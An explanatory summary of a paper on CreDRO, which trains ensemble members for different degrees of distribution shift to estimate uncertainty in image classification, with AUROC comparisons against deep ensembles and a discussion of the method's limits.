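The members of a deep ensemble all train for the same distribution. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, instead train each member for a different amount of shift. Their method, CreDRO, uses the worst-case idea behind distributionally robust optimization. At each step, a member computes its loss on a batch of photographs and learns only from those with the highest losses. For an ensemble of five with batches of 128:

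| Member | Share of each batch used | Photographs used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 64 |
| 2 | 62.5% | 80 |
| 3 | 75% | 96 |
| 4 | 87.5% | 112 |
| 5 | 100% | 128 |

The first member is trained as if hard photographs will become twice as common, and the last as if nothing will change. CreDRO then finds the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each label. Its uncertainty score is the highest entropy of any prediction within those ranges minus the lowest. If two members give "rabbit" 0.5 and 0.9, with "duck" as the only other label, the score is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368.

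Wang and colleagues compared ensembles of 20 ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. These are the AUROCs for detecting images from other datasets:

| Unfamiliar images | Deep ensemble | CreDRO |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.948 | 0.974 |
| Scenes | 0.900 | 0.927 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.906 | 0.925 |
| Clothing | 0.929 | 0.964 |
| ImageNet | 0.889 | 0.911 |

CreDRO was also slightly more accurate on ordinary test images, at 96.4% against 95.7%. Its lead in detection is consistent, but only part of it comes from the new training. Computing the same kind of score from an ordinary ensemble's probabilities raised the AUROC to 0.916 both on scenes and on CIFAR-100, which was about half the total gain or slightly more.

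The amount of shift assumed in training made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues varied the minimum share of a batch that any ensemble member used from 50% to 90%. With five networks, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.914 at both 50% and 90%. They take this to mean that the method doesn't need careful tuning. It could also mean that some extra attention to hard photographs is enough, and that preparing members for different shifts contributes little.

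CreDRO can only change how much each training photograph counts. If some training photographs are foggy, an ensemble member can concentrate on them, but reweighting clear photographs can't create foggy ones. Wang and colleagues still found that CreDRO distinguished corrupted CIFAR images from clean ones better than related methods. On CIFAR-100, though, detection didn't improve steadily as the corruption got worse.

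The researchers' most realistic test of CreDRO used tissue images from five medical centres. The networks trained on images from three centres that used the same make of scanner, and the test images came from two centres that used other makes. When the researchers rejected the most uncertain images first, CreDRO was more accurate on the rest than a deep ensemble. Every test image belonged to one of the two known classes, so the result doesn't extend to images from unknown classes.
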